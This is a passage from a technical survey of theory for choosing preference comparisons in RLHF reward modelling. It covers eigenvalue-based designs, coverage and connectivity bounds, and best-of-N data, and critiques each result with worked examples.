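The proof uses only the size of the allowed region, so the region could also be centred on a pretrained network's parameters. The theorem would then apply to fine-tuning a network that is already almost right. Chen and colleagues say that fine-tuning inspired them to shrink the parameter space.

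They also describe the bound as free of restrictions on the complexity of the reward functions. It avoids the abstract complexity measures in earlier work, but the number of parameters d appears in all three coefficients, and the limits on the derivatives are restrictions too.

### Replacing the unknown parameters

Theorem 1 uses gradients at the true parameters, which nobody knows. Theorem 2 uses gradients at the estimated parameters θ̂ instead, so a collector can calculate them for both labelled pairs and unlabelled candidate pairs.

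This change costs precision. In Theorem 1, the proof measures the slope of the loss in a norm built from the same gradients, which is why the pairs drop out of the noise term. Once the matrix comes from θ̂, this no longer works, so the proof bounds each entry of the slope separately. In place of a₀, the noise term becomes

b₁·√(8d·log(2d/δ)/(α̂n)),

where α̂ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ(θ̂).

For a linear reward, the two matrices are identical, so the theorems can be compared directly. In the example with 10 parameters and gaps within 2, suppose all the eigenvalues equal 0.4. With 10,000 comparisons, Theorem 1 bounds the error norm by 0.52 and Theorem 2 bounds it by 3.3. If the true and estimated weight vectors have length at most 1, the error norm can't exceed 1.26, so Theorem 2's bound adds no information. Lowering that bound to 0.52 would take about 406,000 comparisons.

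This bound requires the eigenvalue, which can be computed, and limits on the network's first, second and third derivatives over the whole parameter space. Chen and colleagues call the bound computable, but useful limits on these derivatives are hard to obtain for a neural network. In practice, the theorem is mainly useful as a reason to raise α̂.

### From the bound to a rule

To get from parameter error to the quality of a policy, the proof divides the error norm by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue. With λ = 0, a policy that maximises the learned reward loses at most

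2b₁x/√α

compared with the best policy. In the linear example, the limit is 1.64 when α is 0.4 and 10.3 when α is 0.01. No policy can lose more than 2 if gaps stay within 2, so only the first limit provides any information. Raising α also increases a₁ and reduces a₂ for nonlinear rewards.

The rule is therefore to collect the pairs that make the smallest eigenvalue as large as possible. Statisticians call this E-optimal design. Chen and colleagues apply it to a network in rounds:

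1. Fit the network to the labels collected so far.
2. Calculate the gradient differences of the labelled and candidate pairs at the fitted parameters.
3. Choose the batch of new pairs that maximises the smallest eigenvalue of the old and new information matrices added together.
4. Label the batch and refit the network, allowing only parameters at which the smallest eigenvalue stays above a target. The suggested target is half the current value.

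Step 3 is impossible to carry out exactly, since there are about 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 of 10,000 pairs. Chen and colleagues suggest adding one pair at a time, always the one that raises the eigenvalue most.

Suppose the gradient products of the labelled pairs add up to the matrix diag(10, 1), which has 10 units of information about the first parameter and 1 about the second. Adding a pair with gradient difference z = (z₁, z₂) adds zzᵀ to this matrix. The smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix M is the smallest value of uᵀMu over all vectors u of length 1. For the new matrix, u = (0, 1) gives 1 + z₂², so the smallest eigenvalue can rise by at most z₂², the information the pair adds about the second parameter.

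| Gradient difference of the new pair | New smallest eigenvalue | New determinant |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 11 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 20 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1.47 | 15.5 |
| (4, 0) | 1 | 26 |

The last row shows how the rule differs from the designs for linear rewards. A D-optimal design would choose the pair (4, 0), which increases the determinant most. That pair also has the highest uncertainty score, 1.6 compared with 1 for (0, 1). The new rule assigns it no value because the first parameter already has plenty of data.

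This is a real difference in which comparisons to collect, but it comes from the decision to guard against error equally in every direction of parameter space, not from the tighter bound. Dividing Zhu and colleagues' error norm by √α to get an ordinary distance would lead to the same rule, whether or not the bound has a floor.

### When the smallest eigenvalue is a poor target

Protecting every direction equally makes the choice of pairs depend on the units of the parameters. Suppose a pool contains two kinds of near-tied pairs, with gradient differences (1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Because each pair of the second kind adds only 0.01 to the matrix, E-optimal design gives that kind 99% of the labels. The estimated gap then has variance 404/n for a pair of the first kind and 4/n for a pair of the second. An even split, which is the G-optimal design, gives 8/n for both. Rescaling the second parameter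 so that (0, 0.1) becomes (0, 1) leaves the rewards unchanged but changes the E-optimal design to an even split. The parameters of a neural network have no natural units, so this dependence is hard to justify if the aim is accurate rewards. Li and Xu also call error bounds conservative when they depend inversely on the smallest eigenvalue.

The greedy version has a separate problem when two directions tie for the least information. If the matrix is diag(10, 1, 1), no single pair can raise the smallest eigenvalue, because a pair adds information in only one direction and leaves another at 1. Every candidate scores the same, including those that add nothing new. This is normal early in data collection, when many directions have no data at all.

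The rule also ignores label information, as the designs fixed in advance do. Step 3 gives recent pairs extra weight, because it averages the old and new pairs separately before adding the two matrices. With 100 old pairs and 50 new ones, each new pair counts twice as much as each old pair.

The constraint in step 4 has no effect on a linear reward, whose gradients are the same for all parameters, but it can exclude the true parameters of a network. If the true reward needs only some of the hidden units, the others can have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those units then don't affect the reward, so the smallest eigenvalue at these true parameters is zero, and the constraint rules them out.

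### Tests

Chen and colleagues compared the rule with uniform sampling on the two-parameter reward described earlier, using samples of fewer than 100 comparisons. To test the rule, they drew the first half of each sample uniformly and used the rule to choose the second half. Over ten runs at each sample size, the rule gave a lower average error than uniform sampling when samples were small.

A calculation at the true parameters explains the gain. Sampling the six possible pairs equally often gives a smallest eigenvalue of 0.31. The best plan for the second half uses about 90% of the labels on (1, 0) against (0, 0), which isolates the first parameter, and the rest on (1, 1) against (0, 0). This raises the eigenvalue for the whole sample to 0.56. In large samples, accounting for label information, the total squared error falls from 22.9/n to 14.8/n, so the rule here needs about a third fewer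 labels than uniform sampling.

The larger test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running. Chen and colleagues generated 10,000 preferences from the simulator's reward function. They trained an 84-parameter network on 100 of these preferences, then added 50 more, chosen either at random or by the rule. The table shows how well each network matched the full set of preferences and how strongly its rewards correlated with the true ones.

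| Training data | Preferences predicted correctly | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 initial comparisons | 73.39% | 0.57 |
| 50 more at random | 77.43% | 0.68 |
| 50 more with the rule | 96.43% | 0.99 |

A policy trained on the third network's rewards also came closer to the performance of one trained on the true reward.

The improvement is very large for 50 comparisons, but the table has one number per method, and Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs or measure of spread. Small networks trained on 150 labels can give quite different results depending on their starting parameters and on which labels they get, so one lucky run could account for part of the gap. The rule was also tested together with the constraint on retraining, and the test doesn't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the chosen pairs. The test compared the rule only with random sampling.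 D-optimal design on the same gradients might have done as well, so the result is some evidence for choosing pairs by their gradients but none for using the smallest eigenvalue in particular.

### Different parameters, same rewards

Networks with different parameters can produce the same rewards. For example, swapping all the incoming and outgoing weights of two units in a hidden layer leaves every reward unchanged. No amount of preference data can distinguish the original network from the swapped one, so the distance between the estimated and true parameters may not shrink even if the learned rewards become perfect.

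Swapping units also leaves the length of the parameter vector unchanged, so if the true parameters lie in the ball around zero that Chen and colleagues allow, the swapped copy does too. The nonlinear theorem would then imply that the estimate approaches both the true parameters and the swapped copy, which is impossible unless the two are identical. They are identical only if the two units have the same weights, and then the data can't be used to distinguish a change in one unit from the same change in the other, so α is zero. As stated, the theorem therefore covers no network with two or more interchangeable hidden units.

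This probably includes the network in the HalfCheetah test. The robot has 17 state variables and 6 motor commands, so a network that reads the current state, the action and the next state has 40 inputs. With one hidden layer of two units and no bias in the output layer, it has exactly 84 parameters. A small region around a good starting point would exclude the swapped copy, which is another reason to read the theorem as a result about fine-tuning.

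Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, have a more serious problem. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes no reward. The parameters can therefore move continuously without changing any gap. Every gradient difference is zero along that direction, so α is zero for every possible dataset. The sharp corner in a ReLU unit also violates the theorem's smoothness conditions.

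A full language model's size alone makes the bound uninformative. Each comparison adds information in one direction in parameter space, so n comparisons cover at most n directions. With fewer comparisons than parameters, some direction has no data and α is zero. A 7-billion-parameter model would need at least 7 billion comparisons before the theorem could apply, and the information matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

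The practical alternative is to analyse only the last layer. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) treats the output just before the final layer as the features, calculates the information matrix for the final weights alone, and uses D-optimal design, among other criteria. For LLaMA's 4,096 features, the matrix has 16.8 million entries, which is manageable. But with the lower layers held fixed, the reward is linear in the features, so the older theory already covers it. The linear version of Chen and colleagues' bound would require about 1.5 million comparisons to guarantee the same error of 0.52 with gaps within 2.

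### Coverage that depends only on rewards

Error bounds on the quality of a policy can still be meaningful when α is zero. Chen and colleagues say that any discussion of error bounds becomes meaningless in that case, which is true for ordinary distance between parameters. But an error in a weight that doesn't affect any response's reward can't lead to a bad choice. In Zhu and colleagues' example with four responses, the third feature was zero for every response, so the smallest eigenvalue was zero, yet the pessimistic policy still found the best response once it had enough data.

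Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid parameters altogether. They ask how far the rewards can be wrong about a particular target policy if they are nearly right about the collected pairs. Write e(y, y′) for the error that a candidate reward function makes in the gap between two responses. Their coverage coefficient is the largest value, over all candidate reward functions, of

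(average of e, with y from the target policy and y′ from a reference distribution) / √(average of e² over the collected pairs),

or zero if that value is negative. A coefficient of 3 means that an error of 0.1 on the collected pairs can hide an average error of up to 0.3 in the target policy's advantage over the reference.

Their method first keeps every reward function that explains the labels almost as well as the maximum likelihood estimate. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case advantage over the reference distribution among these functions. With high probability, this policy falls short of the target by at most

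C_cov · κ · √( c·log(N/δ)/n ),

where C_cov is the coverage coefficient, κ is 1/γ, c is a constant and N measures how many essentially different reward functions the network can represent. For linear rewards, log N is about d times a logarithmic factor, and the result matches Zhu and colleagues' guarantee up to such factors. Exact calculation of the policy is intractable in general, although the paper also describes a practical approximation.

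The shortfall shrinks to zero for nonlinear rewards too, and the bound doesn't depend on a smallest eigenvalue. Swapping hidden units doesn't change the coverage coefficient, which depends only on rewards, and directions that the target policy never uses don't affect it either. Suppose the reward is linear, the matrix is diag(10, 1), and the target policy's responses differ from the reference by one unit of the first feature on average. The coefficient is then at most 1/√10, or about 0.32, and adding pairs along the second axis would not lower this limit. If the target is the reference distribution itself, the coefficient is zero, so the chosen policy is at least as good as the responses in the dataset.

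C_cov is bounded even when the class of rewards is unrestricted. If the reference is the distribution of one of the two responses in each pair, C_cov is at most the square root of the largest ratio between a response's probability under the target policy and its probability under the distribution of the other response. This ratio can grow exponentially with response length. If the target policy makes each token of a 100-token response 10% more likely than the data distribution did, the ratio is about 13,800, and the upper bound on the number of comparisons needed grows by the same factor. Zhan and colleagues proved a lower bound with nearly the same dependence on the ratio, so no method can avoid this growth in the worst case.

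Chen and colleagues object that the coefficient doesn't help choose comparisons because it contains the true reward and a maximum over all candidate functions. This is a fair criticism for neural networks. The smallest eigenvalue is much easier to calculate, at least for a small network, but using it to choose comparisons can mean collecting labels for parameters that don't affect the rewards that matter. Pukdee and colleagues' bound on errors in reward gaps doesn't require a target policy.

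## Best-of-N preference data: larger reward gaps against poorer connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues bound the error in reward gaps for any class of reward functions, including neural networks. Their bound depends on the method used to produce each pair of responses, which a developer can often control. A common method, best-of-N sampling, draws N responses to a prompt and pairs the best one with one of the others. The choice of N affects both which pairs are in the dataset and what reward a model learns from them, whereas the designs discussed so far affect only the pairs.

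### The reward that constructed pairs teach

Suppose a developer draws the chosen response in each pair from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected response independently from another, p₋. The first might be a strong model and the second a weak one, with no annotator involved. For a given prompt, the data then contain y as the winner over y′ at a rate of p₊(y)p₋(y′), and y′ as the winner over y at a rate of p₊(y′)p₋(y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the ratio of these rates should be e^(r(y) − r(y′)). It is, for every pair at once, if

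r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ).

With enough data, the fitted reward therefore approaches this log ratio, up to the usual constant for each prompt. Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that data of this kind can reproduce any set of Bradley–Terry preferences.

The log ratio measures how much more often the strong model gives a response than the weak model does, which need not reflect the response's quality. Suppose a polite refusal makes up 6% of the strong model's responses and 2% of the weak model's, while a correct short answer makes up 10% of both. The refusal gets a reward of log(6/2), or about 1.1, and the correct answer gets 0. The reward model would then predict a 75% chance that the refusal is preferred to the correct answer.

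A developer who already knows the reward r* can also use the formula in reverse, by choosing any p₋ and setting p₊ proportional to p₋·e^(r*). Every choice of p₋ recovers r* with enough comparisons, but some need many more than others.

### Connectivity

Write Δf for the reward gap that a function f assigns to a pair. In its general form, connectivity is

λ_conn = min over f, g of (average of (Δf − Δg)² over training pairs) / (average of (Δf − Δg)² over test pairs),

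where f and g range over all reward functions that the model can represent. If connectivity is 0.1, two functions can disagree ten times as much on the test pairs as on the training pairs, in terms of squared gaps. If the training and test pairs have the same distribution, it is 1.

For a fixed list of items and a uniform test distribution, connectivity is proportional to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of

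Σ_test^(−1/2) · Σ_train · Σ_test^(−1/2),

where each Σ is the information matrix of the corresponding pairs. This solves one problem with Chen and colleagues' rule of maximising the smallest eigenvalue, which depended on the units of the parameters. In the pool with feature differences (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), that rule gave 99% of the labels to the second kind of pair. If half the test pairs are of each kind, this design has a connectivity of only 0.02, while an even split has a connectivity of 1. Rescaling a feature changes neither number.

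Connectivity is still a worst-case measure, so it can rank designs differently from average error. In the pool where 90% of pairs differ in one feature and 10% in another, random sampling has a connectivity of 1 for test pairs from the same pool. The 75–25 split has a connectivity of only 0.83, but its average variance is 20% lower. A collector who cares about average error should therefore minimise it directly where possible, as it is for linear rewards.

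A larger class of reward functions can only lower connectivity, because the minimum is then taken over more candidates. If the class is unrestricted, connectivity is zero whenever a test response never appears in training. For neural networks, Pukdee and colleagues estimate connectivity by training f and g together to make the ratio as small as possible. Training may not find the smallest ratio, so the estimate may be too high.

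### The bounds on gaps and accuracy

The loss depends on the reward function only through the gaps it assigns. As a function of one gap, its curvature is p(1 − p), whatever model produced the gap. The proof uses this fact in three steps:

1. If all rewards lie between −B and B, the curvature is at least c_B, the label information at a gap of 2B. The average squared error in the gaps of the training pairs is then at most 2/c_B times the excess loss, the amount by which the fitted reward's expected loss exceeds that of the true reward.
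2. A standard result limits the excess loss after n comparisons. It uses the Rademacher complexity R, which measures how well the class of reward functions can fit random labels.
3. Dividing by connectivity converts the error on training pairs into error on test pairs.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error in the test gaps is at most

(C / (c_B · λ_conn)) · ( R + log(1 + e²ᴮ) · √(log(2/δ)/n) ).

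The proof does not require the parameters to be unique, so the swapped hidden units that undermined Chen and colleagues' theorem are not a problem here. The bound still assumes that the class contains the true reward and that training finds the function with the lowest loss.

This generality makes the bound loose. It limits the squared error and typically shrinks as 1/√n, so the guaranteed error shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Halving that error takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times under the linear bounds. With rewards between −1 and 1, a connectivity of 1 and δ = 5%, guaranteeing an average squared error of 0.04 takes about 136 million comparisons, even ignoring R and using the smallest constants in the group's proofs. Under Chen and colleagues' linear bound with 10 parameters, guaranteeing the same error on the collected pairs takes about 67,000. The new bound is therefore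 useful for comparing datasets, but not for deciding how many comparisons to collect.

The accuracy bound puts this error into the earlier argument about correctly ordered pairs. For any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − (average squared error)/k².

In the earlier example, a squared error of 0.04 and a share of 90% at k = 1 guaranteed 86% accuracy. Halving connectivity doubles the error bound to 0.08 and lowers the guarantee to 82%. Doubling every true gap while the error stays at 0.04 raises the guarantee from 86% to 89%. The calculation uses the square of the gap size but does not square connectivity.

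### Tests of gaps and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues tested both factors on a synthetic problem with 16 items, each serving as both a prompt and a response. The true reward was the similarity between two items, as computed by a small random neural network, and always lay between −1 and 1. They trained a network of the same shape and measured the fraction of all pairs it ordered correctly.

To test the effect of gaps, they replaced each reward with its rank among the 16 responses, spaced evenly from −0.875 to 1. This keeps the order but makes every gap at least 0.125. The rank-based rewards led to much higher accuracy with few comparisons, mainly because of pairs whose original gaps were small. The advantage narrowed with more data. Ranking probably also widened many gaps that were not small, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of widening the smallest ones.

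The next test varied the rejected responses, making p₋ proportional to e^(α·r*) for α from −16 to 16. Negative values favour low-reward, "easy" rejected responses, and positive values favour high-reward, "hard" ones. Connectivity was highest at α = −0.5 and fell by a factor of about 120 at α = −16 and 660 at α = 16. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

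The labels "easy" and "hard" are somewhat misleading here. For the target reward to stay the same, p₊ has to be proportional to e^((α + 1)·r*), so the chosen responses shift along with the rejected ones. Nearly every pair compares two of the worst responses at α = −16 and two of the best at α = 16. The test therefore shows that comparing only a few responses is harmful, but not whether large or small gaps are more informative.

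In a third test, Pukdee and colleagues multiplied the true reward by a constant and adjusted p₋ to maximise connectivity. Connectivity was always higher than with uniform rejected responses, but accuracy improved only when a large constant made the reward gaps large. The optimisation used the true reward, which someone collecting comparisons wouldn't know.

They then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. Each model was a linear function of fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test pairs all came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, and a separate reward model, Skywork, labeled them. The results are averages over five runs.

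| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity to test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, which fits their low connectivity to general instructions. SHP has the highest connectivity but the smallest reward gaps, and Pukdee and colleagues use these small gaps to explain why UltraFeedback still does better than SHP.

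Four datasets are too few to test an explanation with two factors. HH-RLHF is better than PKU-SafeRLHF on both factors but gives no higher accuracy. The measurements also look unreliable. Connectivity between a dataset and test pairs from its own distribution should be near 1, yet UltraFeedback's is 0.0009, lower than SHP's. The smallest eigenvalue probably reflects a few unusual directions among thousands of features. A learned gap of 10 would mean that the better response wins more than 99.99% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with accuracies of 74% to 82%. Overfitting may have inflated the gaps.

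### Why gaps grow with N

These tests held the true reward fixed. Pukdee and colleagues suggested allowing changes to the data that also change the reward being learned, provided the new reward is still desirable. In May 2026, the same group applied this idea to best-of-N sampling.

Let F(y) be the chance that a random response to the prompt has a reward no higher than that of y. A response at the 90th percentile has F = 0.9. For y to be the best of N draws, all N must be no better than y, and at least one must be y itself. If p(y) is the probability of drawing y, the chance of this is

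F(y)ᴺ − (F(y) − p(y))ᴺ,

which is about N·F(y)ᴺ⁻¹·p(y) when each individual response is rare.

The simplest version to analyse pairs the best of N with a fresh random response. The two are independent, so the log-ratio formula applies. Dividing by p(y) and taking the logarithm gives a reward of (N − 1)·log F(y) plus a constant, so the gap between two responses is

(N − 1) · log( F(y)/F(y′) ).

The gap therefore grows linearly with N. The group also shows that, without the approximation, the gap is N·log(F(y)/F(y′)) plus a term that stays bounded. The responses are ranked in the same order as under the true reward.

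The table shows the gap for three pairs of responses, each ten percentiles apart, and how often each pair appears in the data compared with a dataset that pairs responses at random.

| Percentiles of the two responses | Gap, N = 2 | Gap, N = 16 | Relative frequency, N = 2 | Relative frequency, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20th and 30th | 0.41 | 6.1 | 0.5 | 0.0000001 |
| 45th and 55th | 0.20 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
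| 80th and 90th | 0.12 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Larger gaps mean fewer misleading labels. A fresh response beats the best of N with probability 1/(N + 1), which is 33% for N = 2 and 6% for N = 16. But pairs of poor responses have the largest gaps, and these pairs almost never appear when N is large.

If the rejected response is instead the worst of another N draws, the gap is

(N − 1) · [ log(F(y)/F(y′)) + log((1 − F(y′))/(1 − F(y))) ].

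At N = 16, the gap between the 80th and 90th percentiles rises from 1.8 to 12.2.

In practice, developers usually take the rejected response from the same N draws. The better response then wins every time, so the log-ratio formula doesn't apply, and the fitted gaps would grow forever unless the rewards were bounded. For a convex class of bounded rewards, the group proved that the practical and independent versions produce similar rewards when N is large. The average squared difference in their gaps is at most of order 1/(N − 1) if the rejected response is random, and it shrinks exponentially if the rejected response is the worst.

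### What happens to connectivity

As N grows, the chosen response is more often the best one available. If the rejected response is a random draw, the comparison graph approaches a hub with the best response at the centre. If the rejected response is the worst draw, the graph approaches a single edge between the best and worst responses.

For random rejected responses, the group proved that connectivity lies between

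C · p_minᴺ and D · (p_Aᴺ + p_A),

where p_min is the probability of the rarest response and p_A is the average chance that a response scores no higher than a threshold of one's choice. The lower limit shrinks exponentially, but the upper limit doesn't, because its second term is independent of N. The theorem therefore allows exponential decline without proving that it happens.

For m equally likely responses, unrestricted rewards and a uniform test distribution, we can calculate the answer exactly. If Pᵢ is the chance that response i is the best of N, the pair of i and j makes up (Pᵢ + Pⱼ)/(m − 1) of the data. For errors v that sum to zero, the average squared error in the training gaps is

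Σ vᵢ² · (1 + m·Pᵢ)/(m − 1).

When N = 1, every Pᵢ is 1/m and the factor multiplying vᵢ² is 2/(m − 1). As N grows, the factor for poor responses falls towards 1/(m − 1) but never goes below it, because every response still appears as the rejected one. Connectivity can therefore fall by at most half.

Connectivity does decline exponentially with N when the rejected response is the worst of N, because middling responses are then rarely chosen or rejected. In the independent version with 16 equally likely responses, connectivity is at least 15 times lower than for random pairs at N = 8, and more than 1,000 times lower at N = 16.

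### The accuracy bound and its design rules

The group combined the two effects by setting the threshold in the accuracy bound to N·k:

accuracy ≥ max over k of [ share of test pairs with |log(F(y)/F(y′))| ≥ k + M/N − D·Comp(n)/(N²k²λ_conn) ].

Here M limits the bounded term in the gap, D is a constant, and Comp(n) is the complexity term from the earlier bound, which falls as n grows. Larger N helps through N², because the gaps grow, and hurts through lower connectivity. The group draws three rules from this:

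1. When labels are scarce, use a larger N.
2. When labels are plentiful, use a smaller N and spend the saved generation on more pairs.
3. When possible, change how the model generates responses so that more of them fall between the responses that the reward model must tell apart.

The formula only partly supports the first two rules. The number of comparisons affects only Comp(n), which multiplies 1/(N²λ_conn) and is the same for every N. More data therefore can't change which N makes the last term smallest, and the first term always favours a larger N. The bound can justify a smaller N when data are plentiful, because the benefit of a larger N becomes negligible, but it can't explain why a smaller N would give higher accuracy only in large samples.

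Comp(n) also depends implicitly on N through 1/c_B, because the range B has to be wide enough to include the growing reward gaps. With 16 equally likely responses, the gap between the best and worst raises 1/c_B to at least 33 at N = 2 and at least 1.7 billion at N = 8, while N² grows only 16-fold. The guarantee therefore becomes far weaker as N grows, even if connectivity barely changes.

### Choosing N in practice

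On synthetic data with the same 16 items, larger N gave higher accuracy in small samples, but from n = 8,192 onwards, N = 2 matched or beat all larger values. At n = 131,072, its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of N = 8. These results are averages over 20 runs, with independent rejected responses and a uniform test distribution.

The group attributes this reversal to lost connectivity, but missing information about poor responses is a more likely cause. At n = 131,072, each of the 16 prompts has 8,192 comparisons. With N = 2, about nine of them compare the two worst responses. With N = 8, the chance of any such comparison is about 1 in 30,000. Both responses lose almost every comparison they appear in, so it is hard to tell from the data which is worse. Connectivity doesn't reflect this problem because a comparison with a nearly certain result contributes as much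 to it as any other.

The second experiment used prompts from UltraFeedback and responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with Skywork as the true reward. Larger N again gave higher accuracy in small samples. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 worked as well as on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. However, a smaller N never overtook a larger one, even in the largest samples. The group suggests that connectivity matters less here because the test pairs are not spread uniformly over all responses. Three other language models showed broadly the same pattern, with more variation in small samples.

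Using the worst response as the rejected one gave higher accuracy than using a random one when data were scarce, and about the same accuracy when data were plentiful. This is also hard to explain by connectivity, since connectivity should be much lower for best-against-worst pairs.

### What counts as one label

The first rule assumes that a best-of-N pair takes about as much labeling effort as an ordinary pair. The group says that a simple tournament finds the best of N responses with at most log₂N pairwise comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds. Every response except the winner has to lose at least once, so a tournament takes N − 1 comparisons. For N = 16, that is 15 comparisons in four rounds.

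| | 2,048 pairs with N = 16 | 8,192 pairs with N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses generated | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Selections of the best response | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Pairwise judgments | 30,720 | 8,192 |

At equal accuracy, N = 16 thus takes twice as many responses and 3.75 times as many pairwise judgments. With the mistaken count of four judgments per selection, both options would have needed 8,192 judgments. Finding the worst response as well as the best takes 22 judgments per selection instead of 15.

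Large N saves labels only if selecting one of N responses counts as one label. That may be reasonable for images, the group's example, because people can take them in at a glance. It is less plausible for 16 long answers to a legal question. If annotators make 15 pairwise judgments, best-of-N training also discards most of those judgments, since it keeps only one pair. A developer paying for each judgment should at least compare best-of-N with training on all 15.

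A reward model judged the pairs in the experiment, so labels were easy to obtain. Collecting more pairs with a small N would therefore have been the better choice under the group's second rule.

### Placing responses between those that matter

The third rule follows from the formula for the gap. Suppose a harmful response is at the 5th percentile and an acceptable one at the 15th. With N = 4 and a random rejected response, their gap is 3·log 3, or 3.3. If the developer adds enough mediocre responses between them to move the acceptable response to the 50th percentile, the gap rises to 6.9.

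The group uses "between mass" for the share of responses that fall between the two, but this share alone doesn't determine the gap. Moving from the 50th to the 95th percentile covers the same 45 points as moving from the 5th to the 50th, yet gives a gap of only 1.9. The rule therefore most affects distinctions between poor responses. If the rejected response is the worst of N, the rule works equally well for good and poor responses.

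The group tested the rule in three areas, using N = 4 and 512 pairs. They made responses in a 30-percentile band more or less common, and tried five positions for the band.

The safety experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF. Adding responses from the lowest band improved accuracy the most, while adding responses from the highest band reduced it substantially. Removing low-scoring responses also reduced accuracy. These results fit the rule if the low-scoring responses were mediocre rather than harmful.

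For mathematics, they used GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems. Each test pair contained a correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Rejected answers had an average reward of about 15 and chosen ones about 25, but the model's own answers already clustered around 25. Adding top answers reduced accuracy, as the rule predicts, because it left a smaller share between 15 and 25. Removing answers from the middle band improved accuracy. The judge often scored incorrect answers above correct ones, so the group kept only test pairs in which the judge scored the correct answer at least 2 points higher. The test therefore measures agreement with the judge on problems where the judge was right.

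For general instructions, adding responses from the middle or upper bands lowered accuracy, and removing them raised it. The group takes this as a reason to spread responses across the middle-to-high range of quality instead of clustering them within it, but says the evidence from the reward distributions is weaker.

The safety result is the most convincing, because the group could have predicted it from the rule. The other two explanations depend on where the model's responses happened to fall. With ten variations for each dataset, finding a pattern afterwards is also easier than predicting the best variation in advance. A developer following the rule would need a rough reward model to locate the band, and should test the change on a small batch first.

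### Larger gaps and near-ties

The advice to enlarge gaps doesn't conflict with Zhao and Jun's rule of labelling near-ties, because the two apply to different situations. Zhao and Jun take the reward as fixed, so choosing an easier pair doesn't widen the gap between two nearly tied responses. A collector who needs to know their order has to gather more information about it.

Best-of-N sampling changes the reward itself. Raising N from 2 to 16 increases the reward gap between the responses at the 80th and 90th percentiles from 0.12 to 1.8. The pair's term in Zhao and Jun's ρ*, which is proportional to the number of direct labels needed to find the right order, falls from 289 to 2.6 because the better response wins more consistently in the data.

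Best-of-N sampling still requires difficult judgments, but moves them to the selection step. Someone has to find the best of the N responses, and the top two are on average only 1/(N + 1) of the distribution apart, or about six percentiles for N = 16. The theory assumes that whoever chooses the winner never makes a mistake. Human annotators would choose some wrong winners, and the formula for the gap would then no longer hold.

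The new reward also discards information about how much better one response is than another. It depends only on percentiles, so a prompt whose responses are all almost equally good gets the same spread of rewards as a prompt where some are excellent and others dangerous. Training a policy on this reward would give equal weight to improving its answers to both prompts.

For the ideal policy, raising N has the same effect as lowering β, the penalty for moving away from the initial model. With r = (N − 1)·log F, each old probability is multiplied by e^(r/β) = F^((N−1)/β), which gives exactly the best-of-N distribution when β is 1. With N = 4 and β = 0.1, the policy would match best-of-31 sampling. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) likewise showed that best-of-n sampling is essentially equivalent to RLHF with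 an order-preserving transformation of the reward. A developer who raises N to make the reward easier to learn should therefore raise β in proportion to N − 1, or the trained policy will also move further from the initial model.

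## Collecting comparisons from a model while it is being trained

Best-of-N sampling changes which of a model's responses end up in the data, but the model stays the same until all the labels are in. In online RLHF, data collection and training alternate:

1. The current policy writes a response to a prompt, and either the same policy or another one writes a second response.
2. An annotator, or a reward model standing in for one, labels the pair.
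3. The developer updates the policy and returns to step 1.

In practice, developers collect thousands of labels before each update. They have to decide whether the second response in each pair comes from the initial model, the current policy or something in between. Theorists usually judge a method by its regret, the total reward lost over T rounds compared with the best policy. If regret grows as √T, the average loss per round shrinks as 1/√T.

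### Where the exponential factor comes from

Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that all earlier bounds for online RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model grow exponentially with R. (This work is separate from the 2026 bound for neural network rewards, whose first two authors are also named Chen.)

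The exponential arises when the proofs convert error in the predicted chance of winning, which the labels limit directly, into error in the reward gap. This conversion divides by the slope of the logistic function, which equals the label information p(1 − p). At a gap of 10, the slope is about 5,500 times smaller than at a tie. The conversion factor therefore grows as e^R, and the number of comparisons needed for a given loss grows as its square, e^(2R).

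Better proofs can't remove this factor if the collector keeps choosing pairs in which one response almost always wins. Suppose the initial model's responses have a reward of 0, and training has produced two better responses with rewards of 9 and 10. These beat the initial model's responses 99.988% and 99.995% of the time. Estimating the difference between the two rewards with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 240,000 comparisons with the initial model's responses, but about 20 if the two better responses are compared directly. Large gaps between the initial model's responses and better ones can easily arise in practice, for example when a question has a single correct answer.

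### Optimism and two ways it can fail

A policy that rarely produces a certain kind of response gets few labels on it, so a mistakenly low estimate of its reward can persist. A standard remedy is optimism, which means the learner acts as if each response's reward were as high as the data allow. If response A has an estimated reward of 1.0 ± 0.1 and response B has 0.8 ± 0.5, an optimistic learner tries B, because B's reward could be as high as 1.3.

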